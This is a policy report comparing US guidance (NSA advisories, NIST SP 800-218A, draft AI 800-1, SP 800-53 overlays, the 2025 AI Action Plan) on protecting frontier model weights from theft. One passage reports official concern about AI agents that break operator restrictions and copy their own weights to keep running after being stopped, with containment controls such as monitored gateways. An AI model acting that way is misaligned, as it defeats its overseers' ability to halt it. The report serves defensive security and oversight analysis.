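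Guidance from the first half of 2026 covered the AI supply chain, AI agents and the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting AI systems to other software. *NSA Urges Stronger Security Measures for Model Context Protocol Deployments* (Jamison, 2026) describes the protocol guidance as advice for organizations that deploy or implement the protocol. The agent guidance was for organizations adopting agents in critical infrastructure and defense. Neither was mainly about how developers should protect their model weights.

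In September 2026 the NSA addressed frontier developers directly, in a joint advisory with CISA and the FBI that did not name the center as an author. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of copying abilities from American models through distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, partly through resellers that hid who was asking, and that the Chinese government was likely aware of the copying.

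CISA, the NSA and the FBI recommended three steps, summarized in MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models*. Developers should get better at detecting unusual accounts and queries, subtly alter answers when they suspect distillation, and share intelligence with cloud companies and resellers. These steps don't protect model weights. Isolating the weights wouldn't stop distillation either, because distillation copies a model through the answers its developer sells. The advisory shows that the NSA is willing to publicly name attackers and describe their methods. The agency could do the same in an advisory on weight theft if it had cases it could disclose.

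The center's newest guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for developers that it released with CISA and NIST's renamed AI center on October 16, 2026. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents, systems that can carry out long tasks with little supervision. It covers incidents in which an agent does something significant that nobody instructed it to do and breaks its operator's restrictions. The agencies exclude actions directed by an adversary, so the guidance doesn't cover theft by an outsider.

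The problems of weight theft and agent misbehavior overlap where an agent might copy model weights. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that the agencies single out such copying as a concern because it could let an agent keep running after its operator tried to stop it. The agencies recommend giving agents as little access as possible and sending their network traffic through a monitored gateway that permits only approved connections. These controls would also hinder a human thief who had taken over a researcher's account. Preparing for agents to misbehave could therefore give a developer some protection against theft, although the recommended practices do not specify how capable a thief the developer could then resist.

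### The case for broad advice and its limits

Broad guidance has advantages. The center published its first sheet within seven months, while the Commerce Department spent far longer on a reporting rule it never finished. Because five countries agreed on the guidance, a company with offices in London and Sydney has one set of recommendations to follow. A hospital, a bank and a missile maker can all use the same document, and officials can revise it without a new rulemaking.

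Advice can also become the basis for law, as the diffusion rule showed. But an inspector would have struggled to prove that an operator had failed to follow the sheet's advice on weights, because it calls for hardware protections only "as feasible" and lists the protected vault, two-person control and the minimal interface only as examples. Now that the diffusion rule has been withdrawn, a developer can legally ignore the sheet unless a contract or some other rule requires compliance.

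The lack of ranking seems the more serious fault, because even a company that wants to follow the guidance gets little help choosing among the measures if it can't afford them all. The agencies pick out eight "particularly important" measures at the end of the sheet, including limiting and protecting access to weights, but they don't put the eight in order or connect them to the danger a model poses.

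More precise guidance is possible but takes longer to write. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from NIST's catalogue, to protect weights against organized cybercrime and insiders. The controls address 31 attack routes, and RAND designed them so that a developer could implement them in stages within six to 12 months. The guidance covers only one security level, and RAND published it more than two years after its original report. Like the NSA's advice, it is not binding, but a developer that follows it knows which attackers the controls are meant to stop.

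The NSA would be better placed than RAND to write the levels for state attackers, on which RAND's experts disagreed most, but much of what it knows is secret. All 19 works cited in the 2024 sheet are public documents, including a Google framework and other agencies' guidance, so a reader can't tell how much the promised foreign intelligence contributed. Congress has since ordered more specific security guidance from the center. In June 2026, the NSA's director also gained the power to designate "covered frontier models" based on a classified test of their cyber capabilities, as National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. The agency could use these designations to decide which models need the strongest protection, a decision its 2024 guidance left to each operator.

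## NIST guidance on secure development and model theft

The NSA's 2024 guidance treats frontier developers mostly as suppliers, but NIST wrote two documents for the developers themselves to carry out Executive Order 14110. Special Publication 800-218A, finished in July 2024, covers security during model development. AI 800-1, published only in draft, covers deliberate misuse of a model, including by people who have stolen it. Both documents cover a developer's own weights, but they don't bind private companies, and they leave the developer to decide how much protection is enough.

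### How the software profile works

NIST's Secure Software Development Framework is a general set of practices for producing software with fewer security flaws. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adapts it to AI. The document is a "community profile", meaning the original framework plus additions for one kind of use. It is for companies that train models, companies that build products on them, and customers who buy those products. Readers need the original framework as well, because many of the profile's entries refer back to it.

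The profile sorts its practices into four groups: preparing the organization, protecting software, producing well-secured software, and responding to vulnerabilities. Each practice is a general aim, such as protecting code and data from theft and tampering, and has one or more tasks, which are actions that serve that aim. Under most tasks, Booth and colleagues add recommendations (things a developer should do), considerations (things it should think about doing) and notes. By a simple count, the profile has 20 practices and 48 tasks. Six of the tasks are new, including one devoted to model weights.

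Every task also has a priority. Twenty-one are high, 22 medium and five low. A high priority means that the task is critically important to the security of AI development compared with the other tasks. The priorities rank tasks rather than models, unlike NIST's similarly worded ratings of federal systems as low-, moderate- or high-impact. Protecting weights is therefore the same high priority for a company training a harmless chatbot as for one whose model could help design a pathogen.

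### The tasks that concern weights

Five tasks bear directly on the theft of weights, and all five have high priority.

| Task | What the developer should do | What it should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze the risks (PW.1.1) | Include theft of weights among the threats | Repeat the analysis for later versions of the model |
| Separate and protect each development environment (PO.5.1) | Give people and programs only the access they need to training systems and stored models; monitor training activity and changes to models | Isolate the environments from one another as far as feasible |
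| Monitor development environments continuously (PO.5.3) | Watch every component that holds weights, with alerts when activity passes a risk threshold | None listed |
| Store code so that only authorized people and programs can reach it (PS.1.1) | Treat weights like code; permit only indirect access to them | Prevent all human access to weights; do all development in approved environments |
| Protect weights from unauthorized access and modification (PS.1.3) | Keep weights apart from training data; monitor the confidentiality of closed models; add further measures in proportion to risk | None listed |

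The most demanding of these recommendations is to permit only indirect access to model weights. Researchers could still run experiments through software that uses the weights, but they could not open or copy the file. In the earlier example, the developer would have to delete the research team's exposed copy or put it behind a controlled interface.

NIST does not explain how to build such an interface for a training cluster with several hundred users. Booth and colleagues say their recommendations cover the "what" and that NIST may later add examples of the "how". This is probably fine for a company with a strong security team, but a smaller developer would need a more practical guide, such as RAND's 262 controls for SL3.

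The further measures under PS.1.3 include encryption, digital signatures, approval by more than one person, and "air-gapped" environments, which have no outside network connection. These measures serve different purposes and take very different amounts of effort. A digital signature reveals that someone has altered the weights but doesn't stop a thief from copying them. Encrypting a stored file is routine, while RAND reserves complete network isolation for SL5. Booth and colleagues list all of these measures in one sentence, to be applied in proportion to risk, but give no rule for deciding when a model is risky enough to need an air gap.

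The profile is also limited in scope. It covers gathering data, training, fine-tuning, testing and building a model into other software, but not deployment or operation. Once a developer copies its finished weights to the servers that answer customers' questions, it has to look elsewhere for security advice. Neither the profile nor the NSA's sheet specifically covers a frontier developer serving its own model to the public, although much of the advice in each would still help.

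### How the misuse draft treats theft

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), the second draft of AI 800-1, covers a model's whole life cycle. It sets out seven objectives for managing the risk that someone will use a model to develop weapons, attack computer systems or produce material such as child sexual abuse images. The third objective concerns theft. *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024) lists "managing the risk of model theft" among the objectives of the first draft, from July 2024. In the second draft, NIST describes this objective as protecting the model from unauthorized access "(if necessary)".

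The new wording defines unauthorized access more broadly. It includes obtaining the weights, the code or any other information that would substantially help someone recreate a dangerous model, so the theft of a training method could count. NIST distinguishes this from unauthorized use, in which someone with legitimate access abuses it, for instance by jailbreaking the model. The Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic was about jailbreaks, so this objective would have been of little use in that case.

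The words "if necessary" limit the objective to models whose misuse would be dangerous enough to warrant careful storage. That is reasonable, since a company that plans to publish its weights has no reason to keep them secret, and guarding a harmless model does little for public safety. But the developer decides whether protection is necessary.

NIST ties protection against model theft to the harm the model could cause, which the developer assesses in steps. Before training, the developer forecasts the model's capabilities. It then writes "threat profiles", each describing who might misuse the model, what steps they would have to take, how the model would help with each step, and what harm would follow. It estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. It then assesses whether theft would create or significantly increase the risk, and by how much.

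To answer, the developer should consider:

- the motives and sophistication of the people who might want the model;
- its own compliance with good security practice, as evidence of how likely a theft is;
- insiders who might act alone or help an outside attacker;
- where relevant, the results of simulated attacks on its systems.

The developer should then protect the model "commensurate with risk" and to the extent possible. NIST suggests following existing government guidance, making it harder to move large amounts of data out, and guarding against insiders by limiting who can access the weights or requiring two people to act together. Its strongest advice is that if a model is safe only while it stays secret, the developer should not build it until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft. If the developer learns that the risk has risen, it should adjust or halt development until the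 risk is under control.

A developer that adopts AI 800-1 should stop training a dangerous model if its security is poor. The 2023 reporting duty would have let the developer describe its poor security and continue training.

### Sources without levels

NIST knew about graded alternatives, since it cites RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* twice in this objective, once on the sophistication of attackers and once on protections suited to AI models. It also cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, by Carlini and colleagues, on protections against copying a model through its answers. It refers to its own catalogue of controls and to the software profile for general security practice.

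Under the objective, developers choose which attackers to plan for and which measures to use against them. NIST did not include RAND's five security levels or five classes of attacker, and it did not match kinds of model to kinds of protection.

In the appendix on cyberattacks, NIST separates hackers linked to nation-states from criminals who want money, and divides both by sophistication. Some groups use previously unknown software flaws and custom tools, while others rely on simpler methods and off-the-shelf tools. NIST also notes that people who want a model for hacking may be willing and able to hack the developer to get it. It therefore recommends that developers check whether their security would keep out the attackers they have identified, "potentially up to and including" nation-states.

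The appendix on chemical and biological weapons describes three kinds of non-state attacker: an organized violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with limited expertise. When judging what these attackers could do, a developer can consider whether they could steal weights. The profiles resemble RAND's lower attacker classes in form, but they are meant for estimating who could make a weapon with the model's help, and NIST does not use them to set a standard for the developer's security.

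AI 800-1 comes closer to attacker-based protection than the reporting duty, the export rule or the NSA's advice. A developer that followed it conscientiously would identify its likely attackers and test its defenses with them in mind. However, it does not specify which attackers a given model should be protected against.

### A model that could help with cyberattacks

Suppose the developer from the earlier example expects its next model to give serious help with cyberattacks. It has not started training.

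Under AI 800-1, a developer would begin by looking at how often people misuse models already on the market with similar abilities, and how well those models' safeguards hold up. It would write at least two threat profiles, because NIST points out that a criminal gang and a nation-state might make different use of a model's ability to find software flaws. The gang might want more ransomware victims, while the state might want lasting access to a power company.

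The next step is to estimate harm. In NIST's example, a model automates work that takes up 20% of an attacker's time. Each attack then takes 80% as long, so the attacker can attempt 25% more of them. If ransomware gangs now cause $2 billion of damage a year (an invented figure), the model would add about $500 million. NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple, because the easiest targets may already have been hit or cheaper attacks may attract more criminals. Damage from state espionage is even harder to express in dollars.

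The developer can compare a stolen model with one that stays on its servers. Most of the model's safeguards would fail at once if a gang had the weights, so the model relies on secrecy. The developer should settle its plans for digital and physical security, and go ahead with the model only once it has sufficiently reduced the risk of theft.

The software profile describes much of the practical work at this stage. The developer would add weight theft to its risk analysis, separate its training cluster from its other systems, set up monitoring, and give researchers only indirect access to the weights. Booth and colleagues also advise the developer to document the parts of the process that its secure practices do not cover. A frontier developer's document might be long, because the whole training process is difficult to track.

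During training, the developer would keep testing the model's abilities. If the model was better at hacking than expected, the developer would revise its estimates and possibly its security.

AI 800-1 calls for a team of experts to try to misuse a model before its release. NIST recommends considering each kind of access an attacker might have, from queries through the public service to possession of the weights, and finding the least access that lets the team succeed. The results also help with security planning. If the team fails through the public service but succeeds with the weights, the developer has direct evidence of how much depends on keeping the weights secret.

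The developer would then judge the risk that remains with its safeguards in place, preferably leaving a margin for attackers' future progress. If the risk is too high, the developer should consider changing or delaying the release. For a model that is very good at finding software flaws, NIST suggests giving verified defenders access first so they can fix the flaws. It adds that many organizations are slow to install patches and that some old systems can no longer receive them.

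The software profile offers less guidance at this point. It recommends scanning and testing the model for flaws, providing digital signatures so that customers can detect tampering, and archiving the release. It does not cover the servers that will run the model for the public, but AI 800-1 does. If those servers belong to a cloud company, AI 800-1 recommends that the company also protect the weights, in proportion to the risk.

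A developer's security chief might report that the company could probably stop a criminal gang but not a foreign intelligence service. The developer could conclude that a state would want the model badly enough to steal it, and postpone training. Or it could conclude that a major state already has comparable tools, so theft would add little risk, and proceed. NIST tells developers to discount for tools that attackers already have. Two companies with identical models and defenses could therefore make opposite decisions, and both could claim to have followed the guidance.

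### Comments on the draft

More than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft, according to NIST. Some of their advice bears indirectly on weight security. Chan and Anderljung, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI writing in their own names, wanted NIST to specify what counts as a dual-use foundation model. That definition determines which developers should consider protecting their models from theft. In the second draft, NIST kept the definition from Executive Order 14110, which gives no test score at which a model qualifies.

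The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), by contrast, thought the draft treated dual-use models as more uniform than they are, and wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where technical guidance was lacking. The second draft moved somewhat toward this position, though SIIA's comment may not have been the reason. NIST added "if necessary" to the objective on theft and acknowledged in a footnote that developers may be unable to fully achieve some objectives with current science.

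The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed in its *Response to the RFC on U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's AI-800-1 Draft* that the objectives be arranged by stage of a model's life. Timing matters for protecting weights because a half-trained model may already be worth stealing. NIST kept its seven objectives but added a diagram of when each applies, noting that protection against theft may be relevant at every stage. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy welcomed the added detail on timing and on the roles of other companies.

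### Why NIST lets developers choose

Both documents let developers set their own standards, which is the obvious objection to them. NIST responds that a detailed common standard would be premature and would fit many developers badly.

NIST's AI 800-1 lists several reasons why misuse risk is hard to measure. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can foresee every way to misuse it. Its abilities are hard to predict from its size or the computing power used to train it, and results on one test may not carry over to another. The expertise needed to judge some dangers is scarce, and part of it is secret. Methods for evaluating safeguards are new. A rule that matched specific protections to specific models would depend on measuring all of these things. If the measurements were wrong, some developers would spend heavily on protecting harmless models while others protected dangerous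 ones too lightly.

Booth and colleagues similarly describe the software profile as "not a checklist to follow". Some tasks do not apply to some organizations, and the right choice depends on risk, cost and feasibility and may change as models gain new abilities. A developer that finds a better safeguard than any NIST has listed can use it without waiting for a revision.

Under AI 800-1, a developer that replaces one of NIST's practices with its own can document why the substitute works at least as well. NIST also encourages developers to publish regular reports on their models' risks and how they manage those risks. Such reports would let outsiders compare companies and criticize those with weak standards. Developers could share sensitive details with national security officials instead of publishing them.

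These are good reasons for caution about predicting misuse, but they are less convincing for theft. It may be impossible to know before training whether a model will help much with a biological weapon, but protecting valuable files from intruders is an older problem, and NIST already sets graded baselines for federal systems. One of these difficulties also applies to theft, because a developer may struggle to simulate a well-resourced attacker. But RAND's experts disagreed mainly about SL4 and SL5, so NIST could have offered at least the lower levels as a reference.

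Guidance based on outcomes can still define the outcome precisely, as RAND's security levels do by specifying which attackers a developer must be able to stop. AI 800-1 calls for security "sufficient to prevent unauthorized access" but doesn't specify a common set of attackers for developers to defend against. NIST could have specified one and still left the methods to developers.

The choice also raises the incentive problem that Nevo described. AI 800-1 addresses harm to the public, but NIST invites each developer to weigh costs against benefits and consider its own tolerance for risk. A company under pressure from competitors may tolerate more risk than the public would. Published reports could reveal this, but publishing them is also voluntary.

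### A draft without a final version

AI 800-1 appears to have remained a draft through late 2026. NIST released the second draft on January 15, 2025, days before the change of administration, and collected comments until March. A March 2026 update to Werner's article describes the project as still active as of August 14, 2025. There is no known final version, third draft or notice of withdrawal.

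President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the authorities NIST cited for its draft of AI 800-1. NIST also cited a statute, the National AI Initiative Act, so it could probably still finish the document. For now, AI 800-1 remains a draft, while the software profile is final. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that by May 2026, NIST's security staff and CAISI had turned to another kind of guidance, a series of control overlays for AI systems.

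## NIST control overlays for AI systems

NIST's guidance on secure development and misuse lets each developer decide how much protection is enough. NIST is much more specific about the government's own computers. Its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, comes with three baselines, and an agency can look up which one a system needs. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI through overlays, including one for AI developers. By early December 2026 it had not published a draft of the developer overlay.

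### Controls, ratings and baselines

Each control in SP 800-53 has a code and a short statement of what an organization must do. AC-6, Least Privilege, for example, requires the organization to give people and programs only the access they need for their assigned tasks. Many controls also have numbered enhancements. SC-7 covers traffic at the edge of a network, and its tenth enhancement, SC-7(10), covers exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of data. Some controls have blanks for the organization to fill in, such as how often to scan for software flaws. The fifth revision of the catalogue has more than 1,000 controls and enhancements in 20 families.

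No system needs every control in SP 800-53. An agency first rates each system under FIPS 199, a federal standard from 2004. The agency rates the harm as low, moderate or high for each of three events: someone disclosing the system's information, altering it, or making it unavailable. The highest of the three ratings applies to the whole system and determines its baseline set of controls in a companion document, SP 800-53B.

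| Rating | Expected harm to the organization or to individuals | Controls and enhancements in the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Limited | 149 |
| Moderate | Serious | 287 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic, including loss of life | 370 |

The agency starts with the baseline, fills in the values the controls leave blank, drops controls that don't apply (such as wireless rules for a system with no wireless network), and adds others if it faces unusual risks.

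### Who has to use them

Federal law requires civilian agencies, and contractors that run systems on their behalf, to rate those systems and apply the controls. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* lists SP 800-53 among the NIST publications that contractors must implement under federal acquisition rules and FedRAMP. Separate rules that draw on the same catalogue cover classified and military systems.

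A frontier developer that sells a cloud service to agencies may therefore have to apply these controls to the servers that run it and to any copy of the weights on those servers. The training cluster and the research team's copy in the earlier example would normally fall outside the cleared system, so SP 800-53 is voluntary for them.

The AI overlays are also voluntary, and NIST states that organizations may adopt as many or as few of the suggestions as they like. Other parts of the government could make the overlays mandatory without any action by NIST, since they often turn its advice into rules. The diffusion rule would have done this with SP 800-53 itself.

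### What an overlay changes

*Learn about the New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI* (Pillitteri and Vassilev, 2025) says that an overlay can add, modify or eliminate controls in a baseline, suggest values for the blanks in those controls, and explain how a control works for a particular technology.

The first AI overlay, which NIST (2026) published in outline, fills in blanks in some controls and adds advice to others. For the control on vulnerability scanning, NIST suggests a scan when the system goes into use and after any significant change to the model. For the control on least privilege (AC-6), NIST leaves the requirement unchanged but advises organizations to consider giving each training pipeline and each program that runs a model its own identity, with access only to the data, model files and computing resources it needs. This could stop a hacker who had taken over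 one testing program from reading the weights of every model in the company.

NIST argues for using its existing catalogue of security controls because AI systems mostly need the same protection as other software. This argument is more convincing for theft of model weights than for most AI risks, since weights are files and organizations have long experience guarding files. There are fewer precedents for attacks that trick a model with a cleverly worded request.

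The catalogue also includes procedures for assessing whether an organization has implemented each control. In their presentation, Pillitteri and Vassilev noted that security guidelines for AI are often very high-level and that organizations need guidelines they can assess consistently. NIST's earlier advice to protect weights in proportion to risk would be hard to assess consistently.

### Five use cases and a late first draft

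NIST (2025) released its concept paper for the project on August 14, 2025. It proposed overlays for five use cases:

- generative AI, such as a chatbot that summarizes documents for a company's staff;
- predictive AI, such as software that screens job applications;
- a single AI agent that acts with limited supervision;
- several agents working together;
- the development of AI systems.

Only the last overlay is written for developers. NIST did consider model theft, though. In GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST to release new AI cybersecurity guidance as federal use expands*, a NIST official named Stanley includes stolen models among the problems that cybersecurity can help detect.

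To write an overlay, NIST picks a use case, assesses its AI-specific risks, selects and adjusts controls, and looks for gaps in what organizations already do. Pillitteri and Vassilev illustrated the risk assessment with 13 example risks for generative AI. Most involve tampering, manipulated prompts or leaks of training data, and the list omits theft of model weights. That makes sense for a company that rents a chatbot and doesn't have the weights, but a developer would need a different list.

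NIST originally hoped to issue its first draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it published the outline instead and promised the draft by the end of June. Washington Technology reported in May that Victoria Pillitteri, who manages NIST's Security Engineering and Risk Management Group, expected the predictive AI draft in the summer and the one on agents by early fall. NIST still planned in May to finish the whole series by 2027, a date it had earlier made conditional on resources. As of early December, the project's web page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, listed nothing newer than the January outline.

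NIST called the project Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems until October 20, 2026, when it changed the name to comply with a September executive order on terminology. The new name refers to super intelligence, but the five use cases did not change, and the project still includes an overlay for résumé-screening software.

NIST is also revising its classification of attacks on AI systems, which the overlays depend on. In the January outline, NIST matched each control to attacks in the 2025 edition of the classification. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition focused on agents, open for comment until December 18. NIST will probably have to redo some of the matching.

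### The outline for predictive AI

The outline covers two business uses of AI, predicting when machinery will need maintenance and screening job candidates. In both, NIST assumes that the system has a moderate rating and that the organization already has the moderate baseline in place, so the overlay only has to address what AI adds. NIST asked readers for alternatives and said it would revisit this assumption.

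NIST worked out 11 sample controls in some detail, five of which are already in the moderate baseline. It named 48 more for possible inclusion, though some, such as automatic voltage controls, have little to do with AI.

The sample control most relevant to theft is SC-7(10), on preventing exfiltration, which is not in the moderate baseline. NIST applies it when a model is in use or under maintenance, but not during training. NIST reasons that exfiltration may do less damage during training and that ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. The accompanying advice is mostly about information that leaks through the model's answers.

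This assumption is reasonable for a résumé screener, which a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to steal, but it would be a serious mistake for a frontier developer, whose training cluster may hold thousands of saved copies of its model's weights. NIST has not said that it will use the same assumption in the developer overlay, which would need a different one.

A few of the 48 additional controls could help protect model weights. Under SI-23, Information Fragmentation, an organization splits information across several systems, so an intruder who breaks into one gets only part of it. Another control has the organization use intelligence from all available sources when assessing risk. NIST has listed both by name only, without saying how to apply them to a model.

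### The promised overlay for developers

NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says the developer overlay would map the controls in SP 800-53 to the practices in SP 800-218A and draft AI 800-1, and to the "critical-for-security model artifacts" that SP 800-218A identifies, which include weights. The January outline lists the overlay as the fourth of five planned publications. NIST's May slides, *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), title it "Controls for Developing Secure AI Systems" and schedule it with the other later volumes for 2026 to early 2027.

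Mapping AI security guidance to SP 800-53 controls would be useful even if it added no new safeguards. SP 800-218A briefly suggests approval by more than one person as a possible protection for model weights. SP 800-53 already has a control enhancement for this, AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, which leaves a blank for the actions that need two people's approval. An overlay could fill in the blank with "copying model weights out of the training environment", and an assessor could then test whether one employee can do it alone.

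But a mapping only links existing practices to existing controls. Neither SP 800-218A nor AI 800-1 has graded levels, so NIST would have to add them, along with a rule for assigning models to levels. If it kept the assumption from the January outline, every developer would start from the moderate baseline, whether its model wrote advertising copy or helped design pathogens. NIST doesn't commit to either approach in its description. The description also includes the words "resources pending", so the developer overlay may depend on money or staff that NIST doesn't yet have.

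### The Cyber AI Profile

NIST is also writing a more general document, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). Staff at NIST and the research organization MITRE wrote the preliminary draft, and NIST opened it for comment until January 30, 2026. The profile is organized around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of broad security outcomes that many companies already use. For each outcome, it discusses how to secure AI systems, how to use AI for defense, and how to withstand attacks that use AI.

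The Profile is relevant to model weights mainly because of its guidance on access control. A sample entry that NIST showed in May suggests giving AI agents their own traceable credentials and only the access they need to data, models and tools. An agent that writes test code would then have no access to the weights.

According to Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile*, the draft also proposes a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome. The priorities help a company decide what to do first, but do not depend on how dangerous its model is. NIST expected to release the next draft in the summer of 2026, but does not appear to have done so.

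### A weights file under the moderate and high baselines

Suppose the developer from the earlier example decides to protect its weights as an agency would protect a government system. Confidentiality rates high because disclosure of the weights could help someone build a biological weapon and kill people. If the file became unavailable, the company would restore a backup and lose some revenue, so availability might rate only moderate. The highest rating determines the baseline, so the system gets the high baseline.

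A less scrupulous developer could consider only its own commercial losses, call them serious but not catastrophic, and choose a moderate rating. An agency's officials and auditors may challenge such a rating, but a private company using the rating system voluntarily has no such reviewers.

The two baselines differ by 83 controls and enhancements. The table lists some that matter for theft, along with catalogue measures that neither baseline includes.

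| Part of the defense | Moderate baseline | Added in the high baseline | In neither baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the file | Least privilege (AC-6); multifactor login (IA-2) | Monitoring of accounts for unusual use (AC-2(12)) | Approval by two people (AC-3(2)) |
| Stored copies | Encryption (SC-28(1)) | Nothing specific | Splitting the file across systems (SI-23) |
| Data leaving the network | Control of traffic and data flows (SC-7, AC-4) | Measures to stop encrypted traffic from bypassing those checks (AC-4(4)) | Dedicated measures against exfiltration (SC-7(10)) |
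| Detection | Automated monitoring (SI-4(2)) | Closer monitoring of privileged users (SI-4(20)) | Active searches for hidden intruders (RA-10) |
| Testing | Scans for known flaws (RA-5) | Penetration tests by an independent team (CA-8(1)) | Exercises that simulate a real adversary (CA-8(2)) |
| Equipment | Checks for counterfeit parts (SR-11) | Protection against tampering (SR-9) | Protection against signals that leak from equipment (PE-19) |

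The moderate baseline would already address the research team's poorly guarded copy of the weights. AC-6 would require the developer to remove access from everyone who didn't need it, and SC-28(1) would require it to encrypt the file. The high baseline would make it more likely that someone noticed an administrator opening the weights at 3 a.m.

RAND's SL4 is meant to stop a foreign intelligence service with 100 specialists, $10 million and a year to carry out the attack. Neither baseline requires a second person to approve a transfer, so the service could recruit or threaten one administrator who has a legitimate reason to handle the weights. It could also use a software flaw that nobody else has discovered, which a scan for known flaws would miss, or tamper with equipment or a software update at a supplier before it reached the developer.

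Once inside, the service could move data out slowly. Taking two terabytes over a year requires only about 63 kilobytes a second, less than a typical video call. The high baseline would make all these approaches harder and riskier, and might defeat some of them, but a developer that had implemented all 370 controls would still not know whether the service was likely to fail.

### Can an impact rating stand in for an attacker?

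The high baseline can arguably serve as a rough substitute for a level based on attacker capability. Systems whose loss would do the most damage tend to attract the most capable attackers, so rating systems by harm partly accounts for the threat. The high baseline includes stronger defenses, and RAND listed FedRAMP High, which builds on it, among its SL4 measures. Rating by harm is also easier, because a company can judge the harm a theft would do more readily than it can judge a foreign spy agency's capabilities.

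An impact rating can't substitute for a threat assessment when two systems have the same rating but different likely attackers. A hospital's patient monitoring system rates high because people could die if it stopped, and its most likely attacker is a ransomware gang that wants to shut it down for money. The model weights file rates high because a state might quietly copy it. Both systems start from the same 370 controls, many of which exist to keep a system running through fires, power cuts and equipment failures. Those controls are valuable to the hospital but do almost nothing to prevent theft of the weights.

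The 2013 edition of NIST SP 800-53 listed situations that its baselines did not address, including insider threats and "advanced persistent threats", NIST's term for skilled, well-funded and persistent attackers. An organization facing either was supposed to add its own controls. Both threats are central for frontier developers, so the high baseline is a sensible starting point but not enough on its own.

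The existing catalogue would allow NIST to write a developer overlay that starts from the high baseline, adds the measures in the table's last column, fills in the blanks with demanding values and names the attacker it should stop. RAND's 2026 guide to SL3 already does something close to this. NIST would still need a way to check the outcome, and the exercises in CA-8(2) would be a natural choice if the overlay specified the testing team's skill, time and budget.

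### SP 800-172, the nearest existing model

NIST has already written one set of requirements, SP 800-172, to protect against advanced persistent threats. Companies that handle the government's sensitive but unclassified information normally follow SP 800-171, and an agency can add requirements from SP 800-172 when the information is connected with a critical program or a high-value asset. The 2021 edition of SP 800-172 has 35 requirements.

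Security measures that would suit a frontier developer well include two-person approval for critical operations, a security operations center that runs around the clock, active searches for intruders, isolation of important systems, and decoys that mislead attackers. Some of these are in the SP 800-53 catalogue but in neither the moderate nor the high baseline.

Together, the two publications come closer to an attacker-based scheme than the AI overlays do. They set two levels of protection, chosen partly by how sensitive the information is, and the upper level is meant to counter a particular kind of attacker. However, they protect government information on a company's systems, which would not normally include a developer's own model weights. A company has to comply only if an agency puts the requirements in a contract. The Pentagon does this with some of them through the top tier of CMMC,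 its certification scheme for contractors. The agency also chooses which of the 35 requirements to impose, so two companies facing the same attacker may have different obligations.

"Advanced persistent threat" is also a broad category that could describe a team of ten working for a minor intelligence service or 1,000 specialists with a billion dollars. RAND's scale puts these two groups in separate classes.

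In SP 800-172, NIST also assumes that a determined attacker may get in despite good defenses, so many of the requirements aim to limit the damage and keep the organization working. This suits a missile maker, which can lose one document and still protect the next hundred, but it helps a frontier developer less, because a thief needs to copy the weights only once. A version of SP 800-172 for model weights would have to focus more on stopping an intruder who has already reached the network from taking the file out.

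## The security recommendations of the 2025 AI Action Plan

NIST bases its baselines on the harm a breach would cause and does not specify an attacker. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) specifies one, but only for data centers that serve the military and the intelligence agencies. For frontier AI developers, it recommends cooperation with federal agencies but sets no security standard.

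### What legal force the plan has

The plan resulted from an executive order that President Trump issued in January 2025. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy led the drafting and oversees its implementation (House Science Committee, 2026). The plan contains more than 90 recommendations for federal agencies (Latham & Watkins, *President Trump's AI Action Plan*, 2025).

These recommendations have no legal force by themselves. In the plan's introduction, reproduced with commentary in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the administration describes its objective as "to articulate policy recommendations". An agency could ignore one without breaking the law, though its leaders might have to explain themselves to the White House. An agency could bind a company only by using a power it already had or one granted by a new law. The plan also can't provide funding, which only Congress can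 appropriate.

The introduction treats theft as a priority, since one of the plan's overarching principles is to prevent advanced technologies from being "misused or stolen by malicious actors". But the plan explicitly mentions model weights only in a passage on the benefits of publishing them. The table lists the recommendations most relevant to security and the agencies assigned to each.

| Recommendation | Agencies assigned | What it would protect |
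|---|---|---|
| Write technical standards for high-security AI data centers | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, and NIST with CAISI | Models and data in military and intelligence data centers |
| Work with leading developers to protect their innovations | Defense Department, Homeland Security, CAISI and appropriate intelligence agencies | Developers' own technology |
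| Keep foreign adversaries' technology out of AI infrastructure | None named | Data centers and the energy and telecommunications networks that support them |
| Set up a center for sharing AI threat information | Homeland Security, with CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director | Critical infrastructure |
| Promote secure-by-design AI | Defense Department and Director of National Intelligence, with NIST and CAISI | AI systems the government relies on |
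| Test frontier models for national security risks | CAISI, with other expert agencies | The public and national security |

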